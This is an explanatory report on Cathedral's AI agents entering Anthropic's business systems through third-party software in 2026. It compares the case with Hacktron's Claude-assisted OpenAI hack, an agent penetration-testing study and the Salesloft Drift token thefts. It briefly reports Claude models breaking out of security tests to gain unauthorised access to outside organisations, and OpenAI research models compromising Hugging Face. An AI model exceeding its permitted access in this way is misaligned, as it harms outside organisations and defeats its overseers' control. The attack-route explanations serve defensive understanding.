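# How AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (reported October 2026)

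## What happened, and how do we know?

In October 2026 Cathedral, a young American cybersecurity company, told Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems. The agents had used flaws in other companies' business software, and Cathedral said they needed less than 12 hours. The Washington Post reported this on 26 October, after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report on the test. Anthropic confirmed to the newspaper that Cathedral's researchers had got into a limited set of its sales, human resources (HR) and IT systems. Yildirim's *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied they had reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights, and accused Cathedral of violating the rules of its testing programme. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de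 una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model chooses a step, a program carries it out (for example, by opening a page or running a command), and the model uses the result to choose the next step, so no person has to direct each one. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quotes an Anthropic press release that defines agents similarly, as systems that can run for long periods and complete complex tasks largely without human intervention. This loop suits break-ins well because looking for a flaw in software mostly means trying something, failing, and trying something else.

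Third-party software is software that a company uses but another firm, the vendor, makes and usually hosts on its own computers. Slack, which many companies use for internal chat, is an example. Cathedral's agents reached Slack messages and other data at Anthropic, but this does not mean that the flaw was in Slack. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has publicly named the products the agents entered through or their vendors.

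Cathedral ran its test under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme in which a company invites outsiders to look for security flaws under set rules and pays for valid reports. Yildirim describes it as a programme that rewards researchers who find vulnerabilities, while Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, calls it an authorised vulnerability disclosure programme, a term that also covers schemes that don't pay for reports. Anthropic lists a Responsible Disclosure Policy among the channels through which outsiders can report possible vulnerabilities. The choice of label matters mainly for the two companies' later dispute over the rules.

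Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission, which is why Chowdhary describes them as a company's most sensitive AI asset. Much of the worry about break-ins at AI companies is about weights, so Anthropic's account of how serious the intrusion was depends heavily on its denial on this point.

### Who Cathedral is

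Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein founded Cathedral. All four had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the now-defunct cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation* (Edwards, 2026) gives some of their earlier jobs. Kliger was a senior engineer at the data company Databricks before he joined the DOGE team at the Pentagon, and he then became the Pentagon's chief data officer. Farritor, a former SpaceX intern, led DOGE's cost-cutting at the General Services Administration. Elez also came from SpaceX and held a DOGE post in the Treasury.

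The public first learned of the company on 22 July 2026, when Reuters reported its name, mission and funding. The company, only a few months old, had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the round and took seats on the board, which Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire now fill. Yildirim describes both men as allies of President Trump.

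Cathedral's main business is meant to be military. According to the Reuters report, as relayed by Edwards, it plans to seek US government contracts for offensive and defensive cyber work against American adversaries, and wants a data centre, or a deal with a data centre provider, to supply its own computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*, also describes it as a military cybersecurity company. By late October, at least three federal agencies had hired it, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. The fullest retelling of the Post's article is in Chinese, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from 凤凰网, the news site of the broadcaster Phoenix. It attributes the figure of three agencies to an unnamed senior Trump administration official,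 who added that the administration was working with Cathedral to play through conflict scenarios involving AI.

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let its technology serve autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon put it on a list of firms barred from federal systems. Yildirim, citing Reuters, writes that Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, was involved in that dispute, but does not describe what he did. 凤凰网, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that while at the Pentagon Kliger also took part in official exercises on what would follow if a foreign power obtained the research of a leading Silicon Valley AI developer. That is roughly the scenario Cathedral later tested.

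None of this makes the findings false, and Anthropic has confirmed the core of them, but it does affect how to read each company's account of how serious the event was. Cathedral sells cyber defence to the government, so it gains if officials conclude that a leading AI developer is easy to break into. Anthropic gains if the same event looks small, because it sells to businesses that want to know their data is safe. People familiar with the test told the Post that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems that America's top AI developers face. Cathedral could have had both this public-spirited motive and a commercial one.

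### When it happened

The date of the intrusion does not appear to be public. The rest of the sequence is clearer, though accounts conflict on when Cathedral disclosed its findings.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | Reuters reveals Cathedral's existence, funding and mission | Edwards |
| Not public | Cathedral tries for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and fails, by Anthropic's account, then turns to third-party software | 凤凰网 |
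| Not public | Anthropic's monitoring flags some of the activity; Anthropic shuts off access | Tangermann |
| Earlier in October 2026 | Cathedral discloses its findings through the testing programme and notifies the vendors | 凤凰网 |
| Not public | Anthropic disables the affected products, and turns them back on once the vendors confirm repairs | 凤凰网 |
| 26 October 2026 | The Post publishes its article; other outlets follow within hours | Yildirim |

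Chowdhary says Cathedral disclosed the test on 26 October. The opening line of the article in 凤凰网 suggests it did so on 29 October, the day the article appeared, but the same article later says the disclosure came earlier in the month. This is almost certainly right, because by the time the Post's article came out, the draft had circulated inside the government, an outside expert had reviewed it, and Anthropic had prepared a response. The vendors' repairs would also have taken time. The other two dates seem most likely to come from confusing the disclosure to Anthropic with the news of it.

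A smaller uncertainty is when Anthropic shut off access. Its spokesperson said that monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day". That could mean the day of the flag or the day of the report. If those were days apart, the agents could have stayed inside for days longer under the second reading. Without a date for the intrusion, an outsider cannot tell which reading is correct.

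### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything the public knows about the event came through one article in the Post. The newspaper reviewed a draft report by Cathedral, which the company has not published, put questions to Anthropic, and spoke to several people it did not name. Other outlets then relayed the Post's account. Yildirim asked Anthropic for comment and got no immediate reply, and Tangermann and Europa Press quote statements that Anthropic gave to the Post. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment, according to 凤凰网, so nearly everything the company is known to have claimed about the test comes from the draft. Half a dozen articles agree with one another, but because they rely on the same reporting, they provide about as much evidence as one article of what happened inside Anthropic's systems.

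The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, to review Cathedral's report, and he judged that the researchers had found significant problems. Tangermann writes of "experts" in the plural, but Stamos is the only expert outside both companies whom these outlets name. His judgement is evidence that the findings make technical sense. It is weaker evidence about what happened, because he was assessing Cathedral's description of the test, and nothing in the coverage suggests that he saw Anthropic's logs.

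The unnamed senior official told the Post that Cathedral's report had caused national security concern within the government. This helps show how Washington received the report, but it is weaker evidence of what happened than the headlines might suggest. The official was reacting to the report, and speaks for an administration that is both a customer of Cathedral and a recent opponent of Anthropic.

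What makes the central claim solid is that Anthropic, which had every reason to deny it if it could, did not. Both companies accept that:

- Cathedral's researchers got into some of Anthropic's internal systems, in a test connected to Anthropic's bug bounty;
- they got in through third-party business software;
- the systems they reached included some used for sales, HR and IT.

The figure of under 12 hours comes from Cathedral, and the claim that AI agents found the way in seems to as well. In its reported statements, Anthropic refers to "researchers" and to "Cathedral's activity", and does not say how much of the work the agents did on their own. The published accounts do not describe how much people steered the agents either, even though the agents' role made the story news. The detailed list of what the agents could read, including meeting transcripts and salaries, also comes mainly from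 the draft, though Anthropic's confirmation about HR systems is consistent with it.

Other claims that rest on Anthropic's word include that attempts on its own software failed, that its monitoring gave early warning, and that there is no sign anyone other than Cathedral exploited the flaws. The most important is its denial that customers' conversations, source code or model weights were accessed. Cathedral is not reported to have claimed access to any of these, and a company trying to show how exposed Anthropic was would presumably have said so if it had reached them. This is decent indirect support for the denial, but weaker than an outside examination would be.

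The companies disagree about Cathedral's conduct inside the systems and about how much the findings matter for national security. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose everything it did there, while Cathedral says it kept access to data to the bare minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Chowdhary noted at the time that nobody had independently verified either account, and that still appears to be the case. As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign that Cathedral had released a final report, that Anthropic had published its own account of the intrusion, or that any vendor had publicly described the flaw in its product. The vendors' accounts would be especially useful because the vendors are the only other parties likely to hold technical records of the entry.

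### Not the same as the Claude incidents

In the Cathedral test, someone else's agents entered Anthropic's systems. The event is easy to confuse with four others that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which its own models were the intruders. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken out of security tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). It disclosed a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, on 9 September, as Muncaster describes in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

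## How did the agents get in, and through which products?

Cathedral's agents got in through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic uses. Neither company's account names the products. The two accounts are fairly consistent with each other and describe the start and end of the agents' route, but the public knows almost nothing about the steps in between.

### The route

Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to third-party tools. This account favors Anthropic because it implies that the company's own software withstood the attack. It is also plausible, since attackers who fail to break into a company's own code often target its suppliers.

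According to Cathedral's draft, as reported by 凤凰网, the agents then exploited flaws in software that several companies, including Anthropic, use for administrative and sales tasks, and found a path to sensitive data in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirms in general terms that the path led to a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems.

The description leaves out how a flaw in a vendor's product gave the agents access to Anthropic's data, and several quite different explanations would fit. The agents may have bypassed a login check and seen whatever Anthropic stores in that product. They may have taken over one of the vendor's servers. Or they may have found an access token, a digital key that one program gives another in place of a password, and used it to get into a different system.

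Anthropic kept the affected software switched off until the vendors confirmed that they had repaired it. If the only problem had been a careless setting on Anthropic's side, the vendors would have had nothing to repair, so at least part of the fault probably lay in their products. If so, their other customers may have had the same exposure. Anthropic says it has seen no other intruder, but presumably it is referring only to its own systems.

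Even the number of products is unclear. Tangermann writes of "a business software", while 凤凰网 uses a Chinese phrase that could mean one product or several. Anthropic's spokesperson referred to "these vulnerabilities", so there was more than one flaw, but they could all have been in the same product.

### What the 12 hours measure

The figure of under 12 hours appeared in headlines, but the outlets relaying the Post's reporting differ on when that period started and when it ended.

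The reports differ most visibly on what the agents had done by the end of the 12 hours. Yildirim gives Cathedral's figure as the time they took to find routes to sensitive data, and 凤凰网 words it in much the same way. Europa Press counts up to the unauthorised access itself. Tangermann writes that the agents accessed meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages, "all in less than 12 hours". The headlines *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also put the whole breach within the 12 hours. Fadilpašić's full headline adds that the start-up gained access to employee details and internal messages. Since all of these reports rely on the Post, the differences most likely come from paraphrase.

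The gap between finding a path and reading data may be small. An agent normally has to open something at the end of a path to know that it leads to salaries, so some reading probably happened within the 12 hours. Software can also copy thousands of messages in minutes once it has access. The 12-hour figure doesn't show how much the agents had read by then.

When the 12-hour count starts matters more. Europa Press and 凤凰网 both count from when the agents began running, but neither says which run. If Anthropic is right that several days of failed attempts came first, the 12 hours can't include them. If "several" means three, the whole effort took about three and a half days, seven times the headline figure. People may also have made the failed attempts by hand, and Cathedral may count only the time its agents were running.

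Before the timed part of the attack began, someone must also have found out which outside software Anthropic uses and decided which of it to attack. This may have taken an afternoon or several weeks, and the agents may have done some of this work.

| If the clock starts when | and stops when | an accurate headline would be |
|---|---|---|
| the agents turn to third-party software | they find a path to data | AI agents find a way into Anthropic in under 12 hours |
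| the agents turn to third-party software | they have read the data | AI agents read Anthropic's internal data in under 12 hours |
| Cathedral first attacks Anthropic's own software | they find a path to data | AI agents find a way into Anthropic after days of failed attempts |
| Cathedral starts studying Anthropic's suppliers | they find a path to data | Start-up finds a way into Anthropic after preparation of unknown length |

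The headline in the top row is the best supported, because it is closest to the words that Yildirim and 凤凰网 attribute to Cathedral. Which headline is most useful depends on the question. An estimate of how long a determined attacker would need to get into a company like Anthropic should include the failed days, because a real attacker would have gone through them too. The 12-hour figure is the relevant one for a security team that wants to know how long it has to notice an attack once agents start on a product with a flaw. That figure would be more useful if Anthropic had said when in those hours its monitoring flagged the activity.

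凤凰网 reports that the unnamed senior official in Washington told the Post they were shocked at how little time the break-in took. The official was reacting to the shorter figure, and the coverage doesn't show whether they knew about the days of failed attempts.

### Which products?

Chowdhary pointed out when the story broke that nobody had named the vendors or the specific vulnerabilities, and this still appears to be true. Cathedral says that it notified the vendors and is withholding their names for security reasons. That is a good reason while a fix is under way, because naming the vendors would show other attackers where to look, but it becomes weaker once every customer has the fix. Anthropic has already turned the software back on, but other customers may still be vulnerable, because those who run the software on their own machines each have to install the update.

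Some of the coverage makes the question look more settled than it is, because it seems to merge the entry product, the third-party product whose flaw first let the agents in, with the systems they then reached. 凤凰网 and Europa Press describe the entry product only as software for administrative and sales tasks. Anthropic says the systems reached included sales, HR and IT systems. Chowdhary reports that Cathedral says the agents got in by exploiting HR and IT tools as well as administrative and sales ones. If that is accurate, Anthropic's HR software may have had a security flaw of its own. But HR and IT are also on Anthropic's list of systems reached, so the longer list of entry software may come from merging the two. Sales appears in all of these descriptions, so the entry product may itself have been one of the sales systems Anthropic lists, though that is a guess.

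It is tempting to work backwards from the data to the product. Companies do tend to keep each kind of data in a particular class of product:

| Data | Where companies usually keep it | Where copies often end up |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Video-call products and AI note-takers | Sales records, shared documents, chat |
| Salaries and job offers | HR and recruiting systems | Payroll and electronic-signature products, email |
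| Business contacts | Customer relationship management systems, which sales teams use to track buyers | Marketing, billing and support products |
| Chat messages | The chat product, here Slack | Search tools, AI assistants and archives with a connection to the chat |

These classes of software don't identify a vendor, because many firms compete in each one and copies of the data spread well beyond the product that first held it. An intruder who enters through one product can also reach data in another through an integration, a standing connection that lets one product read or change data in the other. "Administrative" software could mean anything from expense claims to room bookings.

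Few products hold salaries, sales contacts and chat messages together. This suggests that the agents either got into several products separately or got into one that was connected to others. The connected product could have been a company-wide search tool or AI assistant, but nothing in the coverage points to a particular one.

For the same reason, access to the Slack messages is not evidence of a flaw in Slack. An intruder who controls an account or product with permission to read Slack can read the messages even when Slack is working as designed.

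### What Cathedral has not disclosed about its agents

The press accounts say very little about the agents themselves. Four gaps make the result hard to interpret:

- The model. If the agents ran on a model that anyone can rent, many other people could attempt the same thing today. If Cathedral trained or adapted its own, fewer could.
- The number of agents. Twelve hours of one agent's work is a very different effort from 12 hours of a hundred agents working side by side, which adds up to 1,200 hours of work.
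- The cost, which would show whether a criminal group could afford to try this against hundreds of companies.
- How far people directed them. Someone may have typed in Anthropic's name and walked away, or a team of experts may have chosen each target and rescued the agents whenever they got stuck.

Security researchers can publish such details without revealing a flaw that is still open. Hacktron AI's *Security research & insights*, a list of the security company's published work, describes a project in which a researcher had Claude Opus build an attack on the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat app Discord. It took a week of back and forth and $2,283 in model usage fees. The researcher also spent about 20 hours getting Claude out of dead ends. If the description had left out those hours, a reader might well have thought the AI built the attack alone.

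### A documented comparison: the hack of OpenAI

Hacktron also ran the closest parallel to the Cathedral test. In July 2026, three of its researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, got into OpenAI's internal code with help from Claude. Their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published in September, explains each step and gives a timeline, the kind of detail missing in Anthropic's case.

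Like Cathedral, they came in through third-party software. OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, a forum product from another firm. The researchers had looked at Discourse before and considered it a hard target, so they examined the components it depends on. When someone uploads a photo in the HEIC format, Discourse passes it to a conversion program, which uses a small library called libheif to decode it. On 23 July the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of Discourse's standard installation and asked it to check libheif for security problems. Claude found that the installed version lacked certain security fixes. Without them, a specially made image could overrun the memory set aside for it, which an attacker could use to run commands on the forum's server.

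Finding the flaw was easier than exploiting it. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reports that Opus 4.8 could not produce an attack that worked reliably against the default version of Discourse. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to get a working attack overnight.

After taking control of the forum, the researchers still needed a flaw in OpenAI's own single sign-on to reach the company's code. Single sign-on lets people use one account to log in to several services. With the flaw, the researchers could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). One of those people was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub, a service where developers store and share software. The researchers had the employee's Codex propose a harmless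 change to the code as proof, told OpenAI and stopped testing. OpenAI fixed its part about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500. It said the payment was for the flaw on its own side, because its bug bounty excluded attacks on the Discourse-hosted forum.

CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* repeats the researchers' claim that they went from "initial discovery" to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours. Thanks to the timeline, it is possible to check what this number includes:

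- From taking over the forum to proving access to OpenAI's code, the researchers needed roughly eight to ten hours, all on 25 July.
- From their first look at how Discourse handles images, on 23 July, they needed less than 72 hours.
- From the start of their research into leading AI developers, they needed a few months.

Cathedral's 12 hours could refer to any of the three, and outsiders can't tell which without a timeline.

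People chose the route in this case. Jaiswal and his colleagues suspected that the forum's login link could lead deeper into OpenAI, noticed that HEIC images took an unusual path through Discourse, and pointed Claude at libheif. Claude then did technical work that would have taken a specialist much longer. This is very different from an agent picking its own route, but a short news item could describe both cases as "AI hacks AI company".

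The researchers believed they could in theory also have reached Slack messages and emails, because people connect other services to ChatGPT and Codex. They would not have needed a flaw in Slack to do this.

The hack also shows why the agents' way in may not trace back to a single product. OpenAI used Discourse, which relied on libheif, and the version packaged by the Linux distribution Debian lacked the fixes. Hacktron has since found libheif in many other programs, including Slack, GitHub Enterprise and several frameworks for building websites. Even if Cathedral or a vendor names the entry product, the original mistake may be in a component that another company or a group of volunteers maintains.

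### How good are agents at breaking into networks?

A single success doesn't show how often agents succeed, or whether people would have done it just as fast. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The researchers had ten professionals and several AI systems test a large research university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each participant received an account with a student's permissions. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and paid them $2,000 each.

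The team built its own agent system, ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a task list and assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at a time in this trial, and a separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the team scored only the first ten to keep the comparison fair. The team gave findings more points for technical difficulty and for potential damage.

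The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 findings it submitted were valid. Most of the other AI systems did badly. OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, and Claude Code refused the task, although the same underlying Claude model did it without refusing when run in ARTEMIS. The software around a model evidently has a large effect on what the model can do and what it refuses to do, which is another reason the name of Cathedral's model alone would not be enough to judge the result.

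The trial's best-known results, second place and a cost of $18 an hour, both appear in the paper's abstract but belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second used a mix of models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The $18 version ran on GPT-5 alone and came seventh of 15, with barely more than half of its submissions valid. It still did better than five of the ten professionals, at less than a third of the price.

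The most useful result for the Cathedral test may be that all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator-level access to a machine. Skilled people can therefore find a serious way into a large network within about ten hours, so "under 12 hours" is not in itself a sign of superhuman ability. The comparison is loose, though, because Cathedral's target was a leading AI developer, which is hopefully better defended than a university department, and nothing suggests that Cathedral's agents started with an account.

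ARTEMIS and the professionals also had different strengths. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS could immediately send a sub-agent to investigate while it continued its other work, whereas one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers, because it used a command-line tool instead. But it struggled with tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through such an interface, which ARTEMIS missed. ARTEMIS also misread some server replies and reported failed logins as successful. When the researchers gave it hints, it found all four of the flaws they tested it on, so it had more trouble spotting flaws than exploiting them.

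The trial is limited evidence about Anthropic for two reasons. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The rules also put third-party vendors and cloud providers off limits, which excluded the route that Cathedral's agents took.

The models in the trial are also old. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) gives more recent results from a practice copy of a corporate network. An agent system using Claude Opus 4.8 worked through all three of the network's domains (groups of machines and accounts under common management) in 134 minutes, compared with 182 minutes using the older Opus 4.6. Without the surrounding system, the models took three to five times as long to get as far, if they did at all, and often ran out of time on attacks with many steps. The lab had known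 weaknesses and no defenders, so an attack on a real company would probably take far longer. The improvement between versions is more informative than the times themselves, and Opus 5 has come out since.

Tests on real companies remain rare in the published research. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), few research systems specialise in corporate networks, because these can be attacked in so many ways that success is hard to define. The first fully autonomous system that the survey lists for real corporate networks starts from an "assumed breach", with a foothold already inside. Cathedral's claim is about getting that foothold from outside, and there is less published evidence to compare it with.

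The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 3,500 actions in 12 hours. Agents can also get into many systems even when most of their attempts fail. Yildirim, citing Reuters, describes a recent campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents running on DeepSeek and Claude Code against more than 1,200 businesses' websites. The hacker broke into more than 100 of them over several weeks, though roughly 11 in 12 attempts seem to have failed.

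## How can a flaw in a vendor's software open a customer's systems?

Intruders have four well-known ways to get from a vendor's product to a customer's data. They can exploit a flaw in a product the vendor hosts, use a stolen access token, exploit settings the customer got wrong, or take over an account that works in several products. The public record doesn't show which of these Cathedral's agents used at Anthropic, and outsiders can't infer it from the products because nobody has named the vendors. The agents may have combined methods, for example by getting in through a flaw and then finding a token.

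### How business products connect to each other

A vendor that hosts its product often serves thousands of customers from a single installation. Engineers call each customer's share of the installation a tenant. The tenants' data often sits in the same database, and the vendor's code keeps it separate by checking that each record a person requests belongs to that person's company.

Integrations let these products exchange data. Suppose a company wants the chat window on its website to save visitors' details in its sales database. Most products use a standard called OAuth for this rather than giving the chat vendor a password, which usually opens far more than the task requires. An administrator logs in to the sales database, sees a list of the permissions the chat product requests, and approves them. The database then issues an access token, which the chat product sends with every request.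 The token's permissions, called scopes, determine what its holder can read or change. Access tokens often expire within hours, so the vendor usually also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without anyone logging in again.

Thieves want tokens because most work for whoever presents them, like a hotel key card. The administrator has already logged in and given approval, so the thief doesn't need a password or a code from someone's phone. A vendor also tends to hold tokens for every customer that uses the integration, so one break-in at the vendor can yield tokens for hundreds of companies.

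Single sign-on also connects products, by having them all accept a login from one service, called an identity provider. This lets the company shut a departing employee out of everything at once, but anyone who takes over an employee's account can open everything that employee could. Programs have accounts too, often called service accounts, for jobs such as nightly backups. These tend to have broad permissions, and no person is using them who might notice an odd login.

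### Four ways in

The simplest case is a flaw in a hosted product. If the vendor's code omits one of the checks that keep customers' data separate, an outsider may be able to read a company's records without accessing that company's own computers. An intruder who gets into the vendor's servers another way, such as with an employee's stolen password, can read the same data.

A stolen token can do more damage because it gives the thief access to products other than the vendor's. Microsoft (2026) describes two ways that thieves obtained tokens for Salesforce, a widely used sales database, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In some cases they phoned employees, pretended to be IT support, and talked them into approving a malicious app that looked like one of Salesforce's own tools. In others they stole tokens from vendors whose products connect to Salesforce. Neither method required a flaw in Salesforce.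 An over-broad token lets a thief get more, though it isn't a break-in by itself.

Misconfigured settings can expose data even when the product works as designed. Salesforce, for example, lets companies publish web pages for visitors who haven't logged in. The software treats these visitors as a "guest user", and if an administrator gives that user too many permissions, anyone on the internet may be able to read the company's records. Microsoft's alerts for Salesforce include two for suspicious guest activity, which suggests that attackers look for this mistake. Vendors and customers can disagree about who is at fault for the exposure, especially if the unsafe setting was the default.

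An intruder can also take over a shared sign-in or a service account. Describing a group it calls Storm-2949, Microsoft (2026) writes that attackers increasingly target cloud accounts instead of individual devices. With a compromised account, they can use legitimate administrative features to move between systems, often leaving fewer warning signs. In the OpenAI hack, single sign-on similarly allowed an intruder who controlled a forum to reach people's ChatGPT and Codex accounts.

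| Way in | Who can see it | Who can fix it | What the customer's logs would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a hosted product | Mainly the vendor, whose servers handle the requests | The vendor; the customer can only switch the product off or remove its data | Often nothing, unless the vendor gives customers a log of who read what |
| Stolen or over-broad token | The vendor of the product that the token opens, and the customer if it collects that product's logs | The customer or either vendor can cancel the token; the customer can sometimes narrow its permissions | Requests from a familiar integration, perhaps from a new internet address or in unusual volume |
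| Misconfigured settings | The customer, if it reviews its settings, and any outsider who tries them | The customer | Reads by guests or by accounts that have no need for the data, if the product logs reads at all |
| Shared sign-in or service account | The customer and its identity provider | The customer, or the vendor if the account belongs to the vendor's application | Successful logins by a real account, perhaps at odd hours or to products it rarely uses |

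Anthropic's account narrows the possibilities a little. The vendors' repairs suggest that a software flaw was involved. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged some of the activity, which would have been less likely if the agents had only read data on a vendor's servers, so they may have gone on to use a token or an account. This evidence is weak, though, because some vendors give their customers detailed activity logs.

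### An invented example: the meeting-notes tool

In this invented example, a company has 300 employees, and the 40 who work in sales use a meeting-notes tool from an outside vendor. The tool joins their video calls, writes a summary, saves it in the sales database and posts it in the company's chat. It has three integrations, each with its own token. The administrator who sets it up approves every permission it requests, and a year later a colleague cuts the permissions to what it needs.

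| Token for | What the tool needs to read | What the token can read before the cut | What it can read after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Times and guests of upcoming sales calls | 1,200,000 entries (four years, all 300 employees) | 800 entries (next week, 40 salespeople) |
| Sales database | Open deals and the customers involved | 85,000 records (every contact, deal and support case) | 1,600 records (400 open deals, 1,200 contacts) |
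| Chat | Nothing, because it only posts | 2,000,000 messages, including private channels | 0 messages |

Before the cut in access, anyone who stole the chat token could read two million messages. Afterwards they could read none, but they could still post, and employees might trust a fake message that seemed to come from the notes tool. The cut reduced what a thief with all three tokens could read from 3,285,000 items to 2,400, without any change that the salespeople would notice.

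Real companies can't always limit access this precisely. Many products offer only coarse permissions, such as all of a calendar or none of it, and the vendor decides which permissions its tool requests, so an administrator may have to accept the whole list or do without the tool. Narrower tokens also don't protect the meeting transcripts, which the vendor stores itself. The number of items is also a poor measure of harm, because one chat message that contains a password can matter more than a million routine calendar entries.

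### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift, Gainsight and Klue

The thieves who attacked Salesloft's customers in August 2025 were looking for passwords and keys of this kind. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other products, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* explained that the thieves could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to get tokens for any organisation linked to Drift.

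From 8 to at least 18 August, the thieves used these tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves queried customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched what they had taken for passwords and keys to cloud services. Larsen and his colleagues judged that the main aim was to collect such credentials.

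The damage was wider than first estimated. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google's investigators reported that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a detailed timeline from its logs. On the evening of 12 August, the intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the Drift integration's credential and listed the kinds of data in it. Over the next few days, they counted records, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August, about four and a half days after first logging in, they copied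 the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

Cloudflare's team could reconstruct the theft from its logs, but the company began to respond only on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it. Salesloft had asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, but its notice didn't indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to Microsoft's analysis, requests made with a stolen token often look just like the integration's normal work and don't trigger the usual alarms about strange logins, which helps explain why customers can miss this kind of theft. If Anthropic's monitoring did flag Cathedral's agents before Cathedral reported them, it did better than Cloudflare at detecting the access.

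Customers who need help sometimes paste sensitive information into support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen case text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let programs make changes in a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious activity involving them. It also reported that the thieves had taken no attachments and had not compromised Cloudflare's services or infrastructure.

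The stolen Drift tokens did not work everywhere. The sign-in company Okta also used Drift, and according to its *First Drift, now Gainsight*, the thieves tried to use its tokens but Okta's controls stopped them. Okta sells security products, so it has an interest in telling this story, but it is a useful example of how a customer can limit the damage even after tokens are stolen from its vendor.

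In November 2025 Salesforce disclosed a similar theft through Gainsight, which makes software for managing relationships with existing customers. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, says the unauthorised access took place between 23 October and 19 November. Microsoft found that the thieves targeted account details, contacts and support cases.

The number of victims depends on who was counting:

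- Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025).
- The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed 285, as Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, noted from press reports.
- Gainsight's chief executive knew of "only a handful" of customers with affected data, according to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert*.

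Google's figure and the chief executive's could both be right, because a thief may hold a working token for an account without having taken anything from it, and a vendor may not yet know what thieves took from its customers. The hackers' figure is the least trustworthy, because a group that extorts companies benefits from exaggerating its success.

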